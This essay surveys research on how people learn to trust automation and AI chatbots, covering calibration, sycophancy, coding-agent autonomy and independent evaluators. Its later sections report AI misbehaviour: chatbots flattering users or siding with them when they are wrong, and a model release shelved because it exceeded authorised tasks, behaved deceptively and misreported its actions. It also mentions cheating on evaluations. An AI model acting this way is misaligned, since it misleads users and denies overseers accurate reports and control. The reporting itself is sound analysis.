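When people can't check an adviser's answers, they can still judge how confident the adviser sounds. Jones and colleagues cite work by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung, who found that people without feedback could distinguish good advisers from bad ones partly by how confident the advisers were when they agreed. This works only if more confident advisers are also more accurate. In the experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the model was told never to give way, and it usually obeyed. When it disagreed with someone, it won 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% if it conceded. But conceding is more drastic than hedging,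 and the model may have conceded mostly to people who had already stopped believing it. A clean test would have the model give identical answers in either a certain or a doubtful tone.

Agreement is a more misleading signal, because people can mistake it for evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. People whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the responses 9% better and trusted the chatbot more. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in trust may have arisen because people trusted the critical chatbot less, not because they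 trusted the endorsing one more.

Chatbots often side with users who are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Models also often agree with users who are mistaken on factual questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which, when a user simply stated a mistaken opinion, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average.

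A little arithmetic shows why agreement can fool even a careful learner. Suppose a user is 90% sure of each of her opinions. Having no other feedback, she counts a chatbot's agreement as nine tenths of a success and its disagreement as one tenth. A chatbot that always agrees earns a record of 0.90, however little it knows. Now suppose that only 55% of her opinions are right, as with the most confident answers in the adviser experiments. A chatbot that is never wrong agrees with her 55% of the time and earns

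$$0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.54$$

A user who adjusts her trust after every conversation can end up trusting a flattering AI far more than an expert one. Only results that don't depend on her own judgment can correct this.

Flattery can also help a model win people over when it disagrees with them. In conversations where a language model disagreed with the participant, Jones and colleagues found that the model's odds of success were 1.55 times as high when it flattered the person. That would raise a 60% success rate to about 70%. The odds were 2.49 times as high when the model's opening message contained flattery, which makes it less likely that the model was merely praising people who had already changed their minds. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and GPT-5 did very well while flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5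 on the same questions.

A warm tone has a less certain effect. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment with 224 people in which a chatbot that gave compliments was trusted more because it seemed more like a social presence. Agreement raised trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral, because people then saw the agreement as sincere. The effects of praise and agreement therefore don't simply add up, and a chatbot that offers both may seem to have an ulterior motive. In the adviser experiments, the model's friendly questions about people's lives were not reliably linked to its success.

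Citations ought to be the best of these signals, because a reader can follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations relevant to the answer, and others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations increased trust more. Five citations did not increase trust more than one.

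Readers could have spotted a random link by hovering over its number to see the address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%, and more than half of the readers never did. Those who looked trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea that monitoring goes with distrust, which is plausible, but some readers may have become doubtful because of what they saw. Even considering that the readers had nothing at stake, 10% is low compared with the ChatGPT survey, in which 38% of respondents said that they always checked.

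### Updating without results

These results are consistent with the view that people update their trust on evidence. With feedback, participants in the adviser experiments adjusted their trust in the right direction. Without feedback, they had no new evidence, so their trust should have stayed at its initial level, and on average it did, though that level was very high.

The account needs a definition of what counts as a result. A user who gets no sign of whether an answer was right can leave it out of her judgment or count it as a success. If she leaves it out, her trust stays at the level set by advertising, habit and first impressions. If she counts it as a success, her trust rises. For example, a user who does this and notices a quarter of the errors of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time will see errors in 5% of answers and conclude that it is right 95% of the time. The writers whose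 trust rose with every exchange may have been doing something like this.

People who rarely get feedback take longer to learn how far to trust a system. The clerk needed 71 correct drafts in a row before she could reasonably stop checking. If she checked only one answer in ten, as the readers of citations did, she would need more than 700 answers to check 71, and the supplier might have replaced the model by then.

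People who stop checking an automated system also stop learning how far to trust it. This is tolerable with a pump, because most of its faults are obvious. But the better a language model writes, the less a reader can tell from the text alone whether it is right, so a sensible user has to keep checking some of its answers after she has begun to trust it.

### How often people find out

How serious the problem is depends on the share of errors that users eventually discover, which laboratory experiments can't measure. That share surely varies by task. A programmer whose code won't run finds out in seconds. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice comes late, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that nothing may ever settle a question about history or a friend's motives.

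Researchers could measure how often users find out whether a chatbot's answers were right. They would recruit people who agree to share their ordinary conversations with a chatbot and draw a random sample of the answers. Experts who didn't know how the users had reacted would judge which answers were wrong. A day, a month and perhaps six months later, the researchers would ask each user whether they had found out if the answer was right, and how. They would need to ask about correct answers too, because otherwise users could infer from being asked that the answer was wrong.

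If one answer in ten is wrong, a sample of 4,000 answers from many different people would contain about 400 errors. That is enough to estimate the share that users discover to within four or five percentage points, but not enough to compare many kinds of task. Companies that run chatbots have far more conversations and could count how often users return to report a wrong answer. Their logs would miss errors that users never noticed, or discovered elsewhere, such as in a book, without reporting them.

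The same users could rate their trust at each follow-up. If trust rose as fast in tasks where people almost never learn the result as in programming, users would be treating the absence of bad news as evidence that the answers were right. If it stayed flat in those tasks, they would be relying on first impressions, and could still learn from better feedback. To separate these explanations from differences between the tasks, researchers could send a randomly chosen half of the users the experts' verdicts on the answers they had received, then compare how far each half's trust moved towards the chatbot's real accuracy.

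## Whether trust explains why people use a system

Learning how far to trust a chatbot matters mainly if trust affects what people do with it. Most researchers have assumed that it does, and some build the assumption into their definitions. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving automation, defines reliance as the behaviour that results from trust. Under that definition, no experiment could show that people rely on a system without trusting it. Defining reliance as behaviour alone lets researchers test whether trust causes it.

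### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) reported that operators who could run a plant by hand or leave it to a controller used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, meaning confidence in their own manual control. Two operators who trust a controller equally may therefore use it differently if one is more self-confident. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites experiments by Riley and by De Vries and colleagues that found a similar pattern.

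Patton tested the idea with about 150 students in a simulated warehouse. The students matched barcodes while a truck filled with packages, and they had three seconds to dispatch the truck once it was full. An alert signaled when to dispatch and was right for 13 of 15 trucks. After working with and without the alert, the students chose whether to have it on, once for an easy version of the task and once for a hard one.

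Students who never turned the alert on trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it once trusted it about as much as those who used it twice. Self-confidence differed among all three groups and was highest among those who never used the alert. The gap between self-confidence and trust shrank as use rose, as Lee and Moray would expect.

But students didn't turn on the alert only when they trusted it more than themselves. On scales from 1 to 10, they rated their self-confidence at about 6.4 on average and their trust in the alert at about 5.4, yet between 55 and 60% turned it on. People still do the task themselves when they use an alert, so someone who trusts her own eyes more can still want a reminder.

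Patton asked students about trust after they made their choice, so that the question wouldn't influence it. A student who had just turned on the alert may have reported more trust to be consistent. Sheridan suggested in 1989 that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to, so part of the link between trust and use may come from use increasing trust.

Benefit may also affect whether people use a system. Students who first did the task by hand chose the alert more often than those who started with it, the opposite of what Patton had predicted. Working by hand may have taught them how hard the task was without help.

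### A weak correlation

Patton also reviewed 14 articles that measured people's trust with a questionnaire and recorded whether they used an automated system or followed its advice. The correlations between trust and use ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. Patton and Wickens (2024) also call the average correlation "quite low" in the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*.

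This correlation is low. If people turned a machine on whenever their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and both varied equally and independently from person to person, trust would correlate with a single on-or-off choice at about 0.56. The observed correlation is lower, so either other things matter a great deal or the measurements are poor.

The lowest correlation between trust and use, −0.23, comes from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with 18 people. A sample that small could produce this result even if the true correlation were 0.2. The highest comes from an experiment with six people. Participants in an experiment usually work with the same machine for the same short time, so their trust probably varies less than trust does outside the laboratory.

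The correlation also doesn't show what happens when a machine gets better. In experiments that varied a machine's reliability, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Patton cites three studies in which trust statistically accounted for some of the effect of reliability on dependence. So when a machine improves, greater trust may well be part of the reason people use it more, even if the most trusting people aren't its heaviest users.

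In two experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an aid. In the second, people followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more errors, and the analysis traced this to a loss of trust. But in both experiments, the correlation across people between trust in the aid and following it was fairly low.

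An earlier experiment by the same group suggests one reason. People followed the aid 89% of the time when it recommended turning right and passing behind the other ship, as the collision regulations prefer, but only 63% of the time when it recommended turning left. General trust in the aid can't explain the difference, because the aid was the same in both cases. People seem to have trusted the regulations and followed the aid more readily when its advice matched those rules.

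Trust may also be linked to how closely people watch a machine. Patton found that people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But this figure comes from two experiments, one with 35 people and the other with six. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust*, which combines three experiments, also found a link between more trust and less visual monitoring.

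### Trust and AI advice

The link between trust and reliance is also modest for conversational AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people said whether they approved of an expert's view before and after talking to an AI system, and between 38 and 44% changed from approval to rejection. Trust in the system's competence predicted reliance on it less strongly (standardised coefficient 0.21) than people's initial position did (0.48). The other kinds of trust had no clear effect.

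*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.425 between people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation. But within three of the conditions, the correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. Pooling conditions can produce a positive correlation overall if some of them raise both trust and agreement, so the 0.425 deserves little weight. People's general propensity to trust may explain even less, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which it did not predict their reliance on AI.

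In an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. The paper attributes this partly to social barriers, and a chatbot does make it easier to ask a basic question without embarrassment.

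Large surveys that find more people use AI than trust it show that some people use it without trusting it, but not how many. If a survey reports only that 66% of people use AI and 50% trust it, the share who use it without trusting it could be anywhere from 16% to 50%. Researchers need to report how many people gave each combination of answers, and to ask about use and trust for the same task, since someone may use a chatbot for recipes but distrust it on medicine.

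### Users who say they never trusted

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against trust as an explanation for use. The researchers studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. In each city, the researchers also interviewed four participants with a friend or relative, partly to catch differences between what participants said and what others saw.

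Most participants felt chatbots had increased their agency, meaning their ability to shape their own lives. One, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt chatbots had helped her with much bigger things, including leaving a religious cult.

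Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long conversation that it had invented a figure. This didn't make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Beacock and colleagues conclude that older theories of trust may no longer be enough to explain how people use conversational AI. In their view, people judge how a chatbot makes them feel about their own abilities more than they judge the chatbot.

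Four of the nine authors work at Google, which funded the research and sells a chatbot. The other five took part through the consultancy Gemic. The finding that users forgive errors suits Google's interests, but the paper also warns that the gains may be illusory and reports participants' fears of becoming dependent and losing skills.

A bigger problem is that people who stopped using chatbots after a bad error could not take part, so the study could easily miss a large effect of lost trust. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent the public and that ethnography can't establish causes with certainty. Ethnography can show how people explain what they do and how chatbots fit into their lives.

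People's explanations of why they use a system may also be wrong. Sal said that he had never trusted the chatbot, but he continued a long conversation based on a figure he hadn't checked. Nguyen defines trust as not questioning, and by that definition Sal trusted the chatbot until he found the error. Feeling a gain in agency can't be the whole explanation either. Isaac, a young man in Singapore, often used AI to look things up but didn't feel that it made him more capable.

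### Three replies

The betting account can explain most of these cases. By Coleman's rule, if a bad answer wastes a minute and a good one saves four, a chatbot is worth using whenever it is right more than 20% of the time. One participant, a salesman, similarly said that a small chance of error was worth the risk if an error would do little harm. Beacock and colleagues contrast this weighing with trust, but Coleman described acting on it as placing trust.

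Their findings are stronger evidence against Muir's theory that trust grows in stages as a machine proves reliable, because participants' enthusiasm and use rose sharply at the start and then persisted despite failures. The findings are also evidence against the idea that people adopt a system only once it reaches some minimum level of reliability. But the betting account is weak here too, because it can explain any use after the fact by supposing that the gain was large enough. It needs a measure of the gain that is independent of use.

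Another reply is that trust is specific to a task. Someone who says she doesn't trust chatbots may trust one to proofread an email, and a general question about trust would miss this. People can also trust a system whose flaws they know. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) cites a field study in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time while recognising its imperfections. Task-specific trust doesn't explain Sal's case, because he asked for exactly the kind of information he said the chatbot couldn't reliably give.

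A third possibility is that users trust their own ability to catch errors. That would make it sensible to use a system they don't trust. In the earlier checking example, a clerk who caught every error could benefit from an assistant that was right only a quarter of the time. But this confidence can be misplaced. De Jong cites an experiment in which language models improved people's performance and made them overconfident about their accuracy.

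### How much freedom people give coding agents

Usage logs record what people do, so they are a useful check on interviews. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, writes and runs software, and users can approve each action or let it proceed automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

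Anthropic interpreted the rise as a steady accumulation of trust. Its report, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that the program asked for manual approval by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know it. The people who reached 750 sessions were also those who hadn't given up on it. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users, so they may have been supervising it differently rather than less.

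People also use systems out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The company suspects that many users approved requests by reflex. In August 2026 it made an automated check the default on most subscription plans, so a session without manual approval no longer shows that the user chose to work that way.

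People also delegate some decisions much more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value and other differences, Anthropic found that the number of actions rose 9% with each step on a five-point scale of expertise, or about 40% from novice to expert.

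A programmer can use her skill to direct an agent and judge its work, whereas a plant operator's skill at manual control is an alternative to the automation. Greater confidence in doing the work themselves therefore may not lead expert programmers to use agents less, even though Lee and Moray's finding might suggest it would. Researchers should measure confidence in doing a task separately from confidence in checking it. The logs can't be used for this because they don't record how confident anyone felt. Anthropic's model also rated users' expertise partly by how precisely they gave instructions, and precise instructions could themselves lead the agent to do more.

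### Use without a choice

Some people have no practical alternative to using a system. A clerk whose employer has replaced the old files with an automated system will use it whether or not she trusts it, so her trust can't explain why she uses it. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's view that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide.

Whether she can be said to trust the system depends on the definition. Luhmann would call this confidence, not trust. On Lee and See's definition, she can trust or distrust the system because she is still vulnerable to its errors. This definition seems more useful here because her attitude still affects other things she does, such as how many records she checks and whether she keeps a private copy on paper. Patton suggests that an operator who must depend on a system she distrusts may feel more stress, watch it more closely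 and do worse at her other work.

People can also be more or less free to choose whether to use a system. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants, Angela, was working several jobs after losing a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her adviser and her "big sister". Nobody made her use it, but she had few other people to ask. Participants with less stable lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and to report larger gains. Another participant, Nathan, a teacher with many friends, used his chatbot mainly for administrative work. Angela's heavy use does not show that she trusted her chatbot more than he trusted his.

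### Separating trust from need, benefit and habit

A better study would change each possible reason for use separately. Researchers could hire people to write quotations for a month with an optional AI assistant. Everyone would get the same assistant, so its real reliability wouldn't vary, but only a randomly chosen half would see its true record before starting. If seeing the record raised both trust and use but didn't change people's estimates of the time saved, trust would be the likely reason for the increased use.

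To test benefit, the researchers would pay some people per quotation and others per hour, so that saving time was worth more to the first group. To test need, they would give some people a good template for doing the work by hand. To test habit, they would turn the assistant on by default for half of the participants and off for the rest, then remove the default after three weeks and ask everyone to choose again. If those who started with it on still used it more but trusted it no more than the others did, habit would explain the difference better than trust.

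Participants would rate their trust before each choice, so they couldn't adjust their ratings to fit what they had just done. They would rate their confidence in writing quotations separately from their confidence in spotting errors. Researchers would also need to keep paying and questioning people who stopped using the assistant, since they are missing from the interviews and the logs.

The study would need about 350 people to detect a correlation of 0.15 four times out of five, and only one of the studies in Patton's list had that many. If use changed with pay and the template but hardly with the record, people would be using the assistant because it was worth their while or because they had no better option. Trust might still determine how many of its quotations they checked.

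## What well-placed trust would be

Well-placed trust would lead the clerk to check about the right number of her assistant's quotations. She can match her trust to what the assistant can do, keep some distrust even while it works well, or rely on somebody who has tested it. These policies lead to different decisions when the supplier replaces the assistant with a new version.

### Trust that matches capability

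Bonnie Muir argued in 1987 that good trust is calibrated trust. As Kraus and colleagues summarise her idea, a user with calibrated trust neither misuses nor disuses the system. For example, if an assistant gets 90% of drafts right, a calibrated user expects it to get 90% right.

A single number can miss important differences, so Lee and See also consider resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a clerk tries three assistants that get 20, 80 and 99% of drafts right, and her trust in them is 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69. Her average trust matches their average accuracy, but she trusts the best only 0.05 more than the worst, although their accuracy differs by 79 percentage points. With the figures from the earlier checking example, she would use all three and check every draft. She should drop the worst and stop checking the best,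 which would save her another nine minutes a draft.

Researchers can measure resolution even when they can't measure calibration. For example, the final ratings in Yang and colleagues' picture experiment don't show whether anyone trusted an aid too much, but they varied about as much as the aids' reliability did.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An assistant might get 99.5% of standard quotations right but only 60% of those with special discounts. If 3% of quotations have special discounts, it is right about 98.3% of the time. A clerk whose trust is 0.983 is perfectly calibrated overall, and by the earlier arithmetic she should stop checking. But she loses an average of 204 minutes on each discounted quotation she sends unchecked, while checking it would save her 21, so she needs a separate level of trust for discounts.

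The *Royal Majesty* officers' trust lacked temporal specificity, since it didn't follow what the receiver could do at the time. Suppose a drone that looks for potholes is right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, while a person studying the same pictures is right 75% of the time in both. If good weather and storms are equally common, someone who always relies on the drone is right 70% of the time, and someone who never does is right 75% of the time. Someone who relies on it only in good weather is right 82.5% of the time.

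### Prompting people whose trust has drifted

In an online experiment reported in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), people flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to let it look for potholes or to inspect the picture themselves. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's reliability fell from 90% to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drop.

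The software couldn't measure trust, so it inferred overtrust from people's choices. It warned people when they chose the drone during the storm after choosing it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, the message "This choice might not be a good idea" or a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes. A comparison group got no warning. The analysis included 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 had steered the drone too far off the route to inspect enough checkpoints in time.

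| Warning | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a warning, people hardly changed what they did, despite the thunder, the dark pictures and the indicator. Those who read the warning message inspected far more pictures themselves. Inspections also rose somewhat after each of the other warnings, but the differences between those groups and the unwarned group could be due to chance.

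Differences in the share of correct inspections could also be due to chance. But people were right about 86% of the time when they inspected pictures by hand in the storm. If they inspected 63% of checkpoints by hand and left the rest to a drone that was right half the time, they should get about 73% right. If they inspected only 22% by hand, they should get 58%. Both figures are close to the actual results, so the message probably did help.

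It is less clear that the message improved anyone's trust. People may have just obeyed it, in which case they moved their trust from the drone to the warning. Some may also have used the drone because it was faster and they had a time limit, not because they thought it was better. The experiment tested only overtrust, so it doesn't show whether a prompt can persuade a wary person to use a machine that works.

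A bigger difficulty is that the software has to detect when the machine is worse than its user. Okamura and Yamada didn't face this problem because they set the drone's reliability themselves. The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* did not detect that the receiver had lost its signal, so it couldn't have prompted anybody. If a system can detect that its reliability has collapsed, its designers could make it hand over the task instead of issuing a hint.

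According to *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, few studies measure how much people rely on a system after its performance drops, and people who report less trust don't reliably change what they do. Approval prompts have to be rare to work, because people who see too many may approve them by reflex, as Anthropic suspects many Claude Code users did.

### Doubting a system that works

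In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can be reliable and still not deserve a particular person's trust. They imagine a health insurer that uses a program, certified by independent agencies, to estimate a customer's risk of illness, and then raises her premium or refuses to cover her. She has reason to distrust the program because the insurer would profit from overestimating her risk, even if it doesn't do so. She also can't see how the program works, and she may think that no machine should make such a decision.

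Better software wouldn't remove these reasons. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that people distrust the way a system is used in a particular social setting, as well as the system itself. They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative attitude to such a use, based partly on reasoning and partly on a feeling that something isn't right.

Calibration can accommodate much of this. Lee and See define trust in terms of a person's own goals, and an accurate score may not help a customer who wants affordable insurance. If it doesn't, her low trust matches what the program does for her. Her view that machines shouldn't make such decisions is a moral objection that she could hold even if she trusted the score completely.

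The accounts differ about the insurer's motive. If trust is a bet, years of honest scores should wear away her suspicion. Paaßen and colleagues think her suspicion can remain justified, and they have a point as long as only the insurer can see the record.

Distrust doesn't always make people better judges. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments by Schul and colleagues in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies don't work. They also cite Mayo, who calls distrust a "double-edged sword" because it makes people reject correct information too. In one condition of a study described by Lee and See, people with a more complacent attitude to automation noticed 53% of its failures, while less complacent people noticed 19%. So a clerk who distrusts machines in general may still be bad at spotting errors.

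People also need a basis for doubting a system. A doctor can doubt a program's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience, and a computer scientist might doubt it because he recognises a flaw in the image. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that many people have no such knowledge, and that some who have it must accept the result anyway because an employer or a welfare office requires it. They also accept that healthy distrust may delay the use of helpful systems, but they think the delay is worthwhile given past cases of discrimination, data theft and surveillance.

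A more practical objection is that constant checking removes the benefit of automation. Lee and See say trust takes the place of supervision when people can't observe everything directly, and Luhmann thought distrust takes more attention than trust. For the clerk, the strength of this objection depends on how long a check takes. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, checking every draft for 15 minutes reduces her average saving from 53 minutes to 44, which she could accept. If each check took an hour, she might as well write the quotations herself.

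She could check a random sample instead. If she checks one draft in ten, she spends an average of 1.5 minutes per draft. Suppose an update then makes the assistant worse. Each wrong draft has a one-in-ten chance of being in her sample, so an average of nine will slip past before she catches one. In general, if she checks a share $q$ of the drafts and always recognises an error, the expected number that slip past is

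$$\frac{1}{q} - 1$$

This number doesn't depend on how often the assistant is wrong. If errors are rare, the nine take longer to slip past. She can therefore choose $q$ by deciding how many errors she can tolerate before finding out that something has changed. Nine wrong quotations would lose her 90 hours. If she can tolerate only one, she should check half the drafts, and if she can't tolerate any, she has to check them all.

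### Trusting those who vouch

People can also rely on someone else's checks. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the job, not because they know a particular engineer's ability. This is close to Giddens's idea of trust in expert systems. For machines, testers find out what a system does, auditors examine whether a firm does what it claims, and certifiers confirm that a product meets a standard. Liability law makes someone pay when a product fails.

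Institutions can shift the uncertainty about a system, but they don't remove it. Suppose half of the assistants on the market are good, and a test passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An assistant that passes then has an 83% chance of being good. If the tester, hoping for more work from the suppliers, passes 60% of the bad ones, the chance falls to 61%. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so the clerk has to judge the tester's skill and independence rather than the quality of the assistant.

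This is often a good exchange because a tester can see failures that a user can't. To be 95% sure that a system goes wrong less than once in 1,000 tasks, someone would need to see it complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. A laboratory can run that test in a day, but a clerk might never see that many tasks. One tester can also serve thousands of buyers, who can share what they know about its record.

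For the most capable AI models, though, testing is still immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the settings tested. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel added that evaluations are less accurate for systems of several agents than for a single model.

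Testers also depend on the firms they test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. One of METR's main measurements depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model.

OpenAI lists fostering trust as one aim of outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). But trust is well placed only if testing can also reduce it. METR (2026), for example, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had used a staff survey that was too small and not detailed enough.

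Some of this vouching will become compulsory. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that, from January 2028, will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, argues that auditors need deep access to unpublished company information to be credible.

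### A new version of the same system

A system's track record applies only to the version and setting in which it was earned. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its standards in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

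Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new version was better in other ways: it was more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. OpenAI didn't yet know what had caused the decline and planned to investigate.

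Suppose OpenAI had released the model and a satisfied GPT-6 Astra user had switched to it. She would have noticed that it finished more of her tasks, and her trust would probably have risen. She would have been much less likely to notice that it had used a tool without permission, especially if its report left that out. Because she would have based her trust on the results she could see, it would have moved in the wrong direction.

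Calibration therefore has to start again, at least partly, with each version. Suppose a clerk can stop checking drafts once the error rate is below 2.5%. To be 95% sure that a new version meets that threshold, she needs to see 119 correct drafts in a row from it. The old version's record is still some evidence, since the same firm built both, but it is weaker evidence than the new version's own record.

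Healthy distrust would have helped the user only if it had led her to compare a log of what the model did, kept by other software, with what she had allowed. Checking only whether the work was good would have reassured her.

OpenAI's tests found the problem, and abandoning a planned release is expensive, so the decision is some evidence that the company takes its standards seriously. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to announce. Outsiders can't tell what the tests missed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

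Vouching goes out of date, as experience does. A footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the review covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. The test setting matters too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Such a test offers little assurance about an agent that can use a firm's files and accounts.

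### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that these evaluators could follow a model's development and investigate the decisions behind its behaviour, whereas outside testers usually see a model only before its release. This makes embedded evaluators promising for systems that change often.

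Whether the public can rely on embedded evaluators depends on the terms of their work. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the firms they assess.

Publication has been just as contentious. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right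 to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and only removes confidential information.

The agreements that followed gave evaluators more freedom. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees moved into Anthropic in October. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove passages that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

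One of these, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It can't report what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of organisations but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

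An evaluator's right to announce that something is missing may be more useful than it seems. Readers can't judge evidence they never see, but they can lower their trust when an evaluator objects, and a company that knows this has a reason to remove less. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

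Trust in an evaluator should also be functionally specific, so the clerk shouldn't take these reports as a reason to stop checking her quotations. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which has little to do with whether they calculate discounts correctly.

### Which answer suits which case

How people should decide depends on what a check takes, how soon they learn about errors and what an error would do.

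| Checking | Feedback | Possible loss | Example | What to go by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Frequent | Small | Code for a private website | Own results |
| Cheap | Rare | Small | Quotations and summaries | Spot checks, and more of them after an update |
| Cheap | Frequent or rare | Irreversible | An agent that wants to delete files | A check every time |
| Costly | Frequent | Small | An automatic pump on a plant with spare capacity | Own results, with a warning when conditions change |
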